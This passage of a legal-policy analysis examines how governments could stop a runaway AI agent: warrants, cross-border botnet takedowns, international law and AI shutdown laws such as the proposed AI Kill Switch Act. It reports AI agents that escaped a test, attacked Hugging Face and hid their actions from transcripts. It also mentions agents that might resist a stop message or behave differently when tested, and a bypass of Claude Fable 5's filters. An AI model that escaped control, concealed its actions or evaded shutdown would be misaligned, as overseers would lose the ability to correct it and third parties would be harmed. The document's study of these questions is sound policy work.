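An emergency might justify acting without a warrant. In *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006), the Supreme Court allowed police to enter a home without one when they reasonably believed somebody inside was seriously injured or about to be. An agent interfering with hospital equipment could create a comparable emergency, but one that was only using processors in an insurance office probably would not. Investigators would not need to identify a criminal before acting in an emergency. The exception would have to apply to each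 machine, so danger at one hospital would not justify entering hundreds of unrelated computers.

Perez observes that Congress has not enacted a regime for stopping AI systems. Removing the reference to section 1030(a)(5) from ground B would not fill this gap, because Rule 41 warrants would still cover only evidence of crimes, illegally held items, property used in crimes, or people. A better solution would be a separate civil order based on unauthorised damage and danger to others, regardless of anyone's intent. It could keep the Rule 41 safeguards of a judge, a limited period and notice to owners.

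### Describing software that changes

The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to particularly describe the place to search and the things to seize. The Exchange warrant did this by listing the web address of every shell. The Kelihos warrant identified computers by their infection, since investigators could not list thousands of machines that joined and left the network.

An agent that rewrites its own program would soon make a list of file names out of date, so a warrant could instead describe features that are harder for the agent to change. If the agent uses a hosted model, these might be its account key and the requests it sends. If it carries its own model, the weights are probably the best identifier, because an unmodified copy has the same digital fingerprint as the original. Compressing or retraining the model would change the fingerprint, so investigators would need a second way to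 recognise it.

The features must also distinguish the agent from lawful software. Thousands of companies may run the same open-weight model, and a warrant for "any machine containing this model" would cover them all. Requiring a second feature, such as a stolen password or a connection to a known hijacked machine, would reduce the risk of including lawful users. A warrant for "any program that behaves like the agent" would probably be too vague, since it would let investigators decide what they could delete.

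A warrant might cover machines that the agent reaches later. In *United States v. Grubbs* (2006), the Supreme Court approved warrants that take effect when a specified event happens, if there is probable cause to believe it will happen. For an agent, the event could be both identifying features appearing on another US computer. The judge could require investigators to report each new machine within a day. This would be faster than applying for a new warrant each time, but no court appears to have approved such a warrant for software that chooses its own targets.

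### Testing a removal command

Before deleting the Exchange web shells, the FBI tested its command on its own server and checked that other files and services kept working. It also obtained a technical evaluation and briefed an outside expert. One careful test can reveal a lot about a short script, because the script normally responds the same way to the same command.

Investigators can test the removal of an AI agent too, especially if the developer gives them the model and program. But an agent may respond differently each time, depending on its task, its recent messages and the files it finds. It might shut down after a stop message in one test and try to restore itself in the next. Investigators would need to repeat the test many times in realistic conditions, including on machines where the agent had already run for several days.

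If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 successful tests, it could therefore be as high as about 1%, or ten failures on 1,000 hijacked machines. This assumes that test conditions resemble those on the real machines, but an agent that recognised a test might behave differently.

Investigators can reduce the uncertainty by choosing a method that does not depend on the agent's response. For example, they can have the operating system freeze all the agent's processes at once, so the agent has no chance to respond. They would still have to test whether they had found every process and whether freezing them affected the owner's software. On a virtual machine, the host could pause the whole machine from outside, which is more reliable but also stops the owner's work.

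## Machines in other countries

A warrant or an injunction normally authorises action only in the territory of the state that issued it, but an agent can hijack machines anywhere. The basic rule comes from the *Lotus* case (1927), in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may make laws about what people do abroad but may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless international law permits it. Congress can therefore make it a crime to attack an American computer from Peru, but the FBI needs Peru's agreement to search a computer there.

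The FBI has tried to keep to this rule in its clean-ups. Against the KV botnet, it identified the infected routers in the US and sent the removal command only to those, leaving the foreign routers to other governments, according to Yamaguchi (山口, 2025), in *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価*, a commentary for the research institute of Japan's defence ministry. For many countries, foreign machines are most of the problem. In 2024, over 99% of the attack traffic that Japan's police observed came from foreign addresses, according to *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025), an official summary by Japan's National Cybersecurity Office (内閣官房国家サイバー統括室). An address shows only the last machine in a chain, which may itself be hijacked, but somebody still has to clean that machine.

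A court can sometimes stop a machine in another country by giving orders to a company within the court's jurisdiction. For example, a US judge can order an American cloud company to suspend a virtual machine in its Frankfurt data centre. Other countries may object. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that made Google remove certain websites from its search results worldwide, but a federal court in California then blocked enforcement of the order in the US. This method doesn't work if no company within the court's jurisdiction controls the machine, as when a clinic in Peru runs its own server.

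### Asking the other state for help

The traditional channel is mutual legal assistance, in which one state formally asks another to use its own law to collect evidence or seize equipment. A ministry in each country usually checks the request, and a local court may then have to approve it. In 2014 the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention found that replies typically took between six months and two years. States have since agreed on faster channels, some of which are not yet usable.

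| Channel | What a state can obtain | Speed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | Evidence, searches and seizures by local authorities | Typically 6–24 months in 2014 | In force under many treaties |
| Urgent preservation, Budapest Convention, Article 29 | A provider keeps data for at least 60 days | Contact points answer around the clock | In force among about 80 countries |
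| Consent, Budapest Convention, Article 32 | Access to stored data in another member country | As fast as the person consents | In force among the same countries |
| Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention | Customer details directly from foreign providers; other data in emergencies | 30 days for customer details, less in emergencies | Needed five ratifications and was still short of them in mid-2025 |
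| UN Cybercrime Convention | Preservation and legal assistance among more countries | No general deadline | Opened for signature in October 2025; needs 40 ratifications |
| EU e-evidence regulation | Data directly from providers serving the EU | 10 days, or 8 hours in emergencies | Applies from August 2026 |

These channels are mainly for collecting evidence. A preservation request can stop a cloud host from deleting a customer's records, but the agent can keep running in the meantime. Mutual legal assistance is the slowest channel in the table and the only one that states regularly use to have a foreign server seized. In practice, police who know each other arrange urgent seizures informally, and the state where the server is located then acts under its own law.

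Article 32 looks like the most promising provision for a hijacked machine. It lets police in one member country access data stored in another if they have the "lawful and voluntary consent" of someone with lawful authority to disclose it. The machine's owner can give that consent, but the committee has advised that a hosting company usually cannot give it for its customers. The article covers accessing or receiving data but does not mention changing or deleting it, so it more clearly allows foreign police to look for the agent than to remove it. China, India and Russia have not joined the convention.

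Some countries also object to foreign officials working on their territory even when the machine's owner agrees. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it an offence to carry out official acts in Switzerland for a foreign state without permission. A developer that helps a Swiss owner at the owner's request is not normally acting for a state, so it may be able to start sooner than its own country's police could.

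The Second Protocol would speed up cooperation in emergencies, which it defines as situations posing a significant and imminent risk to a person's life or safety. This definition resembles the US test for entering without a warrant and would exclude many agents for the same reason. The UN convention could eventually include countries that refuse to join the Budapest Convention, but it does not authorise cross-border clean-ups either. Under its Article 5, the convention does not entitle a state to perform functions in another state's territory that the other state reserves for its own authorities.

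### Three clean-ups that crossed borders

Police have altered computers abroad or sent messages to them without asking each country first. In the three best-known cases, they took over servers on their own territory and waited for the infected machines to connect.

Dutch police were the first to take over a botnet and use it to reach infected computers in other countries. On 25 October 2010 they took control of 143 servers that ran the Bredolab botnet from LeaseWeb, a hosting company in the Netherlands. They then used the botnet to put a message on infected computers around the world telling the owners about the infection. The operator retaliated by flooding LeaseWeb with traffic from 220,000 computers he still controlled, but Armenian police soon arrested him. Some command servers in Russia and Kazakhstan kept running.

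The seizure was an ordinary step in a Dutch criminal investigation, but the warning was harder to justify. Dutch law at the time gave police no express power to run a program on victims' computers, at home or abroad. Critics objected that the police had used strangers' machines without permission, just as they accused the operator of doing. The police could fairly answer that the program only showed a message and left the owner to remove the malware.

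French police went further in 2019 by removing malware from computers abroad. The malware, Retadup, was a self-spreading program that used infected computers, mostly in Latin America, to generate cryptocurrency. Researchers at Avast, a Czech security company, found a flaw in how it communicated with its command servers, most of which were in France. Anyone who controlled a server could use the flaw to make the malware delete itself. With a prosecutor's approval, the gendarmerie replaced a command server on 2 July with one that did this, and it eventually cleaned more than 850,000 machines.

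A French prosecutor can authorise the gendarmerie to replace a server in France, but that approval has no legal effect in Peru, where many of the infected computers were. The best argument for the operation is that the gendarmes did not seek out foreign machines and only replied to those that connected to the server. But the reply was meant to change those machines, and it did. A government that used this method against an agent would be sending the stop message described earlier.

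The largest dispute was over Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malware, including ransomware. Police from eight countries took over its servers in January 2021. According to an FBI affidavit quoted by Hasherezade and Segura, researchers at the security company Malwarebytes, a foreign partner replaced the malware "on servers physically located in their jurisdiction" with a file of its own. The partner was Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA. Infected machines downloaded the file as if it were a normal update. The file redirected their traffic to police servers and was set to uninstall Emotet on 25 April, three months later. The delay gave organisations time to check for other malware that Emotet had brought in.

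TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that the BKA described the redirection, which affected more than 50,000 systems, as a way to collect evidence. That is a plausible basis for recording which machines connected, but a much weaker one for uninstalling the program, which, if anything, destroys evidence. According to heise online's *Botnet Plug-X*, many experts thought the BKA had at least pushed the limits of the law, though the operation is now generally regarded as a success.

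There were practical objections too. The uninstaller was very simple, but one of its steps, moving the Emotet file to another folder, failed, though nobody reported harm. An expert quoted by CPO Magazine warned that a removal program could damage a machine with an unusual configuration, and that hostile states could copy the method and disguise their attacks as clean-ups. The second risk is more serious, because an owner who finds unknown code from a foreign server can't easily tell a clean-up from an attack. Emotet returned in November 2021, on newly infected machines.

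No government appears to have protested publicly against the Retadup or Emotet clean-ups. That is some evidence that states tolerate the harmless removal of criminal malware, but weak evidence of a legal rule, because many states may not have known which machines were affected.

### Letting each state clean its own machines

A slower method avoids most of these objections. The French company Sekoia took over an address that machines infected with the PlugX malware contacted for orders, and found that PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. Sekoia could have sent the command to tens of thousands of machines itself, but it offered governments around the world an interface for ordering the removal on machines in their own territory. Thirty-four countries received data through Europol, the EU's police agency, and by early 2025 ten had used the command, according to heise online. Sekoia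 also offered a version that cleaned infected USB sticks, but called it "highly intrusive" and warned of legal difficulties.

Germany did not take part. The BKA told the magazine that it lacked emergency powers against cybercrime at the federal level, which is hard to reconcile with its bolder action against Emotet. It may have felt safer acting within its own criminal investigation, but it gave no explanation. German authorities passed warnings to internet providers, although they knew from experience that few owners act on them. If a country takes this position, no other state can lawfully act on machines there without its consent, and a copy of an agent left running there could reinfect machines elsewhere.

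The method was also slow. France began its clean-up in the summer of 2024, many months after Sekoia gained control of the address, and the FBI finished in January 2025. Authorities could leave PlugX in place that long because its operators had abandoned it, but they could not leave an agent that was still copying itself for a year.

Operation Endgame, a series of international actions against malware since 2024, is the largest attempt to organise cross-border takedowns in advance. Its first phase, in May 2024, took down more than 100 servers. In June 2026, police removed a program called SocGholish from about 15,000 hacked websites (Palmer, *Operation Endgame Disrupts Network Linked to Major Ransomware Gang*, 2026). Authorities from four countries took part in the removal (ICTjournal, *Operation Endgame*, 2026). Europol announced that the wider June action, which also targeted the Amadey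 and StealC malware, dealt with 326 servers and 142 domains (Albanian Daily News, *Global Cyber Strike Disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC Malware Networks*, 2026).

The latest phase, announced on 12 November 2026, involved nine countries. They seized 235 servers and 257 domains and cleaned 681 websites infected with Gootloader, as Otto (2026) reported in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*. The work was largely divided by where the servers were. Dutch police took down 14 Gootloader servers in the Netherlands, and six of the 120 servers linked to CastleRAT, a tool for controlling computers remotely, were Dutch. They had also monitored for new StealC servers since June and taken down 80 of the 102 they found, according to Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026). Continuous monitoring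 of this kind would work better against an agent than a single day of action.

It is less clear how the clean-up of the websites followed national borders, because the Dutch announcement gives neither the sites' locations nor the legal basis for changing them. According to B.T.'s *Politiet har fjernet skadelig kode fra 681 hjemmesider* (2026), the criminals had got into the sites with stolen passwords, and police told the owners how to improve their security.

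Some networks are almost impossible to divide by territory. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reported that the peer-to-peer Sality botnet had up to a million machines worldwide at its peak. Only four countries took part in the August action against it. Redirecting such a network, as the FBI did with Kelihos, changes infected machines wherever they are, and those machines may pass the change on to others in more countries. Agents that share instructions with one another would present the same difficulty.

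### Powers to enter or disable machines

A state needs a domestic legal power to clean machines on its own territory, and these powers vary between states more than descriptions of joint operations suggest. The table omits powers aimed specifically at AI systems.

| Power | Who authorises it | Threshold | Oversight | Machines abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: access and neutralisation by police | An independent commission, before a designated officer acts under police command | Urgent need to prevent serious harm to life, body or property | The commission; reports to parliament | Only national police, after consulting the foreign minister |
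| Australia: data disruption warrant | A judge or tribunal member | Suspected offence carrying at least three years in prison; disruption likely to help frustrate it | Commonwealth Ombudsman | A foreign official must agree, unless the location cannot reasonably be determined |
| Australia: intervention in critical infrastructure | Home affairs minister, with the agreement of the prime minister and defence minister | Serious cyber incident that the operator is unwilling or unable to resolve | Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security; a parliamentary committee | Aimed at Australian infrastructure |
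| Netherlands: police hacking power | Prosecutor, with an investigating judge's authorisation | Serious crime and urgent need; a higher bar for blocking data | Justice and Security Inspectorate | Needs legal assistance once police know the machine is abroad |
| UK: targeted equipment interference by police | Chief officer, with a judicial commissioner's approval | Necessary and proportionate, usually against serious crime | Investigatory Powers Commissioner and Tribunal | Most forces need a connection with the British Islands |

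Japan's power is the newest and the best suited to a runaway agent. Parliament passed two laws on Active Cyber Defence in May 2025, and the power to enter and disable machines took effect on 1 October 2026. According to the National Cybersecurity Office, officers log in remotely, for instance through a flaw in the machine, and check which programs are running. They then stop or delete the attacking program, or change the settings to shut the attacker out. They can also order the machine's administrator to do this. The express mention of settings avoids the American dispute over whether a warrant to seize data also allows officers to change settings.

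The threshold for police action depends on the danger, and the official summary does not mention a suspect or criminal intent. Whether the agent escaped by accident should therefore matter less than it does under the US warrant rules, although a court might still ask whether the agent's activity is a cyberattack. If there is no time to ask the commission, the police can act and notify it promptly afterwards. Yamaguchi notes that they must also notify the machine's administrator.

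Japanese officers must follow the procedure for foreign machines unless they have reasonable grounds to believe that a machine is in Japan. Dutch police may proceed while they cannot reasonably find out where a machine is, but must request legal assistance once they know it is abroad. The Dutch rule is faster, but it gives police a reason not to find out where a machine is. Both rules would matter for an agent that hides its location behind relays.

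Japan's armed forces have a separate power, which they use jointly with the police on the prime minister's order. It covers highly organised and planned attacks from abroad on important computers, so it would fit a foreign state's agent much better than one that escaped by accident. The government's power to collect communications data, which should help it find attacking machines, does not start until November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Without waiting for that power, the government announced in October, after a surge in attacks, that it would disable the computers they came from, as Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Regierung kündigt harte Maßnahmen gegen Cyberangriffe an*.

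The Australian warrant, the Dutch power and, in most cases, the British warrant depend on a suspected crime, so they have the same weakness as the American warrant when an agent escapes by accident. The British warrant must also be for obtaining communications or other information, so police who only wanted to disable an agent would probably need an older power to interfere with property under the Police Act 1997. Australia's infrastructure power does not require a suspected offence, but it would not cover a hijacked laptop. Parliament also set the power to issue the Australian warrants to expire after five years, in September 2026, so police can apply for new ones after that only if Parliament has extended it.

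Germany may fill the gap the BKA complained of. A 2026 draft law would let the BKA forbid the operation of a computer system, block or redirect traffic, and delete or alter data on systems that may belong to third parties, even without telling those affected. Herpig, a specialist at the think tank interface, objects that the thresholds are vague and that the draft lacks clear rules for preserving evidence or reporting how often police use the powers. Herpig also doubts that the federal government can assume these powers without amending the constitution, which leaves public safety mostly to the states. These are good objections, but they are mainly reasons to add safeguards, since relying on warnings that owners ignore also harms third parties.

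### Acting without the other state's consent

A domestic power makes an action lawful only under that country's own law. When officers access a machine abroad without the other state's consent, the first question under international law is whether they have violated that state's sovereignty. Governments disagree about the answer, and Yamaguchi describes two main views.

Germany and Canada hold that a cross-border operation does not violate sovereignty if its effects are negligible. Stopping one unwanted program on an office server could well have effects that small. The African Union's 2024 common position treats unauthorised entry as a violation in itself, with no minimum threshold of harm, and China also counts unauthorised penetration of networks on its territory as a violation. Britain is more permissive than Germany and does not accept a separate rule on sovereignty in cyberspace, though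 it does recognise a ban on coercive intervention.

So Germany might consider lawful the same clean-up that China considers unlawful. A government could try to reduce the risk by testing its commands and limiting what they change, and Japan's government has told parliament that its measures should not significantly affect a machine's normal functions. Outside parliament, however, a senior administration figure compared the new power to the ability to strike enemy bases, according to テレ朝NEWS's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026). A foreign government that read this would have reason to doubt that an intrusion was only a repair. *Cyber Briefing Series Paper 3* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that operations through foreign infrastructure can lead to escalation.

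If an entry violates sovereignty, the state can still try to justify it as a countermeasure or on grounds of necessity. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes against another state to make it stop its own unlawful conduct. It must be proportionate and temporary. Necessity does not require wrongdoing by the other state, but the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state.

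### Countermeasures and an agent that no state controls

Countermeasures are poorly suited to stopping a runaway agent because they respond to a state's breach of international law, and the country where a hijacked machine is located has normally committed no breach. Under the rules on state responsibility, private conduct counts as a state's own only in limited cases, for example if the state directed or controlled it. The conduct of an agent that nobody controls is even harder to attribute to a state than that of a criminal gang, which a government might be sheltering.

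The usual way around this is due diligence, the duty of a state not to knowingly let people use its territory to harm other states. The International Court of Justice applied it in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), after Albania failed to warn ships about mines in its waters. If a government learns that copies of an agent are attacking hospitals abroad from its territory and does nothing, it may breach this duty. The injured state could then respond with a countermeasure, perhaps by disabling the copies itself. But Yamaguchi notes that states still dispute how the duty applies to cyber operations. The duty also applies only if the state knows about the harm, so the injured state would have to warn each country involved and allow a reasonable time for a response. A countermeasure is therefore possible against a government that refuses to help, but of little use in the first hours.

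The developer's home state may also have breached the duty if it knew the agent was attacking other countries and did not use its powers over the developer. A countermeasure against that state would put pressure on the one government that can order the model's servers shut down. It would not justify entering hijacked machines in third countries, because those countries have their own rights.

Necessity is a better fit because it does not require a wrongdoer. Japan's official summary names it as the ground for acting on foreign machines, and the expert panel that advised the government thought it easier to use than countermeasures. Germany also accepts that necessity may justify active measures in limited circumstances. The conditions are strict. The Dutch government says mere inconvenience is not enough, and gives a complete loss of internet access and a severe blow to financial markets as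 examples of a grave peril. An agent disabling a power company's control systems could meet that standard, but one only copying itself and using spare processors probably would not, even on thousands of machines, unless there was evidence that it was about to cause comparable harm.

A state must also show that it had no other effective way to avert the danger. Blocking the agent's traffic, cutting off its model or telephoning the other government may be enough. Contact points that answer around the clock make it harder to claim that nobody could be reached. Yamaguchi advises planning the response beforehand and trying milder measures first, which would leave a record that the state had considered them. A reviewer should judge the decision by what officials knew at the time, since the alternatives will look better in hindsight.

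A state cannot rely on necessity if it contributed substantially to the danger, and this is the condition most likely to cause trouble. A private developer's carelessness is not automatically attributed to its government. But a government could be accused of contributing if it knew about earlier escapes and did not intervene, and its position would be worse if its own agency was running the agent. A British government institute ran the July test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. If an agent from such a test had spread to machines abroad, Britain would have found it hard to plead necessity for pursuing it there.

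Gruetzemacher expects dealing with an AI system entrenched around the world to require either coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty. A state that acts unilaterally has not acted unlawfully if it meets the conditions for necessity under international law, though it may still have to pay compensation for the damage.

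## Government orders to developers and infrastructure companies

A government can also try to stop an agent by ordering the developer to stop serving the model, or a cloud host to suspend the machines the agent runs on, without touching the hijacked machines itself. Such an order doesn't have to depend on finding a criminal, and the company that receives it can often comply within hours. But few governments have clear power to issue one. In the US, that power has only been proposed in a bill, and the government used export controls when it forced two AI models offline in June 2026.

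### What AI laws provide

Government agencies have stopped harmful AI systems. Of the 241 stops in Perez's incident data, agencies or executives ordered 58 and courts ordered 41. California's motor vehicle department, for example, suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after its flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. These regulators could act because the companies needed their approval. Nobody needs approval to run an AI agent on a rented server, so a regulator has no approval to withdraw.

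Perez also surveyed forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies written for AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and a Vietnamese one. Of these, only the EU act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law are aimed at a system already running. The Californian act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labels on AI-generated content.

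None of the forty in force covers the infrastructure layer, meaning the servers, processors and power supply that an agent depends on. They therefore leave out three of the six places where someone could interrupt an agent.

The headline figure slightly understates existing legal authority. Thirteen of the forty laws surveyed are American state laws on companion chatbots, and without them the count is seven out of 27. The survey also leaves out general laws, such as a Japanese law that lets authorities order a machine's administrator to remove an attacking program. But the gap at the infrastructure layer remains however the laws are counted.

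The US has no AI law that lets anyone halt a running system. An executive order from June 2026 gives AI security tasks to five senior officials without naming a lead, and it disclaims any power to require government approval of new models. California and New York require large developers to report serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer, but neither state's law lets officials halt the model. A voluntary accord that the president and six companies signed on 29 September recommends audits and does not mention halting. According to Perez, the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding a model but not for stopping one that is running.

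### Article 93 and the research exemption

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a stop button, and organisations that use them to suspend use if they have reason to think there is a risk. Neither duty applies yet, and neither fits the case of an agent on a hijacked machine, because the machine's owner never chose to use it. National regulators can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system, but the company may have up to 15 working days to comply.

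Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about harm across the EU.

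It is unclear whether this power covers a model that is still being tested. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Act did not cover the research model behind most of the July attack. The Commission could reply that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the Act requires providers of the riskiest models to assess dangers from development as well as use.

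The first reply is weak because the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and OpenAI meant its test to stay inside one. The second reply is better, but it applies only to companies that already provide a covered model. In practice, withdrawing a model from the European market also would not stop a test on the developer's own servers. A request for risk-reduction measures might, so the Commission would do better to rely on that.

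### Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization comes closer to a general emergency power. The head of any central government agency may ask companies that develop, use or provide AI services to activate an "emergency shutdown" when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could ask a company to activate one it never built. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government, with no organisation to support it, would work in an emergency. Korea's newer AI law mentions emergency shutdown once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

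Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete of the national laws. Under Article 12, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. The responsible agency can also require a suspension or recall without waiting for the company to fail to act. For systems that were running before the law took effect, the government has a temporary power to act on a risk of serious harm before any incident. The law is sensibly drafted, but Vietnam would struggle to enforce an order against a developer in California.

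| Power | Who may use it | Trigger | Main weakness against a runaway agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 93 | European Commission | Where necessary and appropriate | Mostly about availability on the market; may not cover unreleased models |
| Korea, Article 60 | Head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Companies need not have built a shutdown function |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | Responsible state agency | Serious incident | Hard to enforce against a foreign developer |
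| China, 2026 rules on human-like AI | Regulators | Provider refuses to correct a violation | Ends a service to the public, not copies of a model elsewhere |

The Korean law's trigger would not have covered the July attack because the attack endangered nobody's life. The Vietnamese law's trigger might have covered it, if the attack counted as a serious incident. Neither law specifically addresses cloud hosts, so an agent that ran its own model on rented machines could fall outside both.

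### The June 2026 export-control directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, with filters that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, went only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

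The government justified its directive by saying that somebody had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration came from researchers at Amazon, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bypass let Fable 5 find software flaws and show how to exploit them. The government did not publish the directive, state its legal basis or disclose a specific national security finding.

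Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government kept its reasons private, so outsiders cannot easily judge the technical dispute. That secrecy supports Anthropic's complaint about the process. Access returned in stages and was fully restored only after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the bypass.

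Three days after the directive, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein published the essay *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* in Lawfare. Perez cites it as an example of how people commonly discuss stopping AI, and criticises the kill-switch metaphor. A switch is a device, whereas the June dispute was about who may use it, on what evidence and with what right of appeal.

The directive is a poor legal precedent for stopping a runaway agent. Export controls restrict foreigners' access, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept serving Americans. An agent using a key stolen from an American customer might then have kept running. The directive would also have been hard to challenge if it rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most decisions made under it from the usual statute for suing federal agencies.

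The government can also get companies to do what it wants without issuing an order. Later in June, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest at the government's request, although its agreements with the government were only voluntary.

### Other borrowed powers

Several older American statutes contain emergency powers, but none is a good fit.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president could use it against a foreign gang running a stolen model, including by blocking the gang's accounts with American cloud hosts. The Act would not easily cover an agent that escaped from a laboratory in California. It also excludes personal communications and informational materials. That exclusion helped persuade federal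 courts to block restrictions on TikTok in 2020, and a company might argue that it also protects a model's output.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over communications facilities. The president can do this to radio facilities after proclaiming a national emergency, but to wire facilities only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. No president appears to have used the section to shut down part of the internet. Closing a network to stop one agent would also cut off everyone else on it.

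The Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to prioritize its contracts. The government might use this power to get technical help from a cloud host, but Congress designed the act to secure production rather than to stop services.

The Department of Homeland Security has a narrower power, which works well, to order civilian federal agencies to protect their own systems. In December 2020 its cybersecurity agency ordered them to disconnect or switch off SolarWinds Orion, network software that Russian intelligence had compromised. The department could issue a similar order to stop an AI agent running on those agencies' computers, but not one running on a hospital's.

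### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would fill part of this gap. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off particular users and shut the model down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

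A company would have to meet several conditions to be covered. The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must operate the system, or another that incorporates it, and offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in combined revenue from the system in the previous calendar year.

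The revenue test, read literally, would exempt every new model, because a model released in 2026 earned nothing in 2025. A court might treat successive models as one technology, and the department could change the definition by rule. But Congress could fix the problem more simply by counting revenue from all of a company's models.

The government could give an order after a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside testing:

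- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

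Perez criticises the bill for reacting to completed incidents rather than imminent harm. That is fair for the second kind, but the other three don't require harm, so the government could act as soon as an agent was out of control. Overreaction may be a more serious problem, because a customer service agent that pursued the wrong goal for an afternoon could technically count as a loss of control. The main protection against this would be the requirement that any order be proportionate.

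The company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. Before giving an order, the secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm its compliance, which the government would check.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. These review provisions are an improvement on the June directive, although the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for ending it.

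Penalties would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. However, a violation caused by a technical defect would not count if the company corrected the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This exception makes sense for a faulty record-keeping system, but it would also excuse a shutdown mechanism that failed when the government needed it, which is the failure the bill is meant to prevent.

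An order would go to the company offering the model and would not authorise it to enter other people's computers. This is enough to stop an agent that relies on a hosted model, but not one running on hijacked machines that hold their own copies. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train can run on a cluster of only a few, and that it may be infeasible to prove to other states that every copy is gone. A developer could truthfully confirm that it had shut down its own service while the agent kept running elsewhere.

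### Whether the bill would have covered the July attack

The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI announced its role in the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to two reasons the bill might not have applied to that attack. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

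Most of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not sell. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released in 2026 and so had no 2025 revenue. The bill's definitions would have excluded both models unless a court grouped them with OpenAI's older products.

The testing exclusion is more open to dispute. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended once the agents left that environment. OpenAI could answer that "other structured testing" doesn't require a controlled environment. The government's reading makes more sense, because a law about loss of control should cover a test that gets out of control. Congress could resolve this by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

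If the exclusions did not apply, the attack would probably qualify. The agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had not given them, and some tried to keep their transcripts from showing what they had done.

An order would still have come too late. When Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, nobody had identified them as OpenAI's, so the department would not have known whom to order. OpenAI realised on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that the agents were its own. Its report would therefore have been due on 4 August, after it had shut the models down.

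If what OpenAI's staff found on 27 June had counted as a covered incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by 12 July, the day after the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. An earlier report might have led an official to ask why the tests were still running. But OpenAI would first have had to recognise the episode as reportable, and its on-call staff saw no need even to stop the run.

### Congress in December 2026

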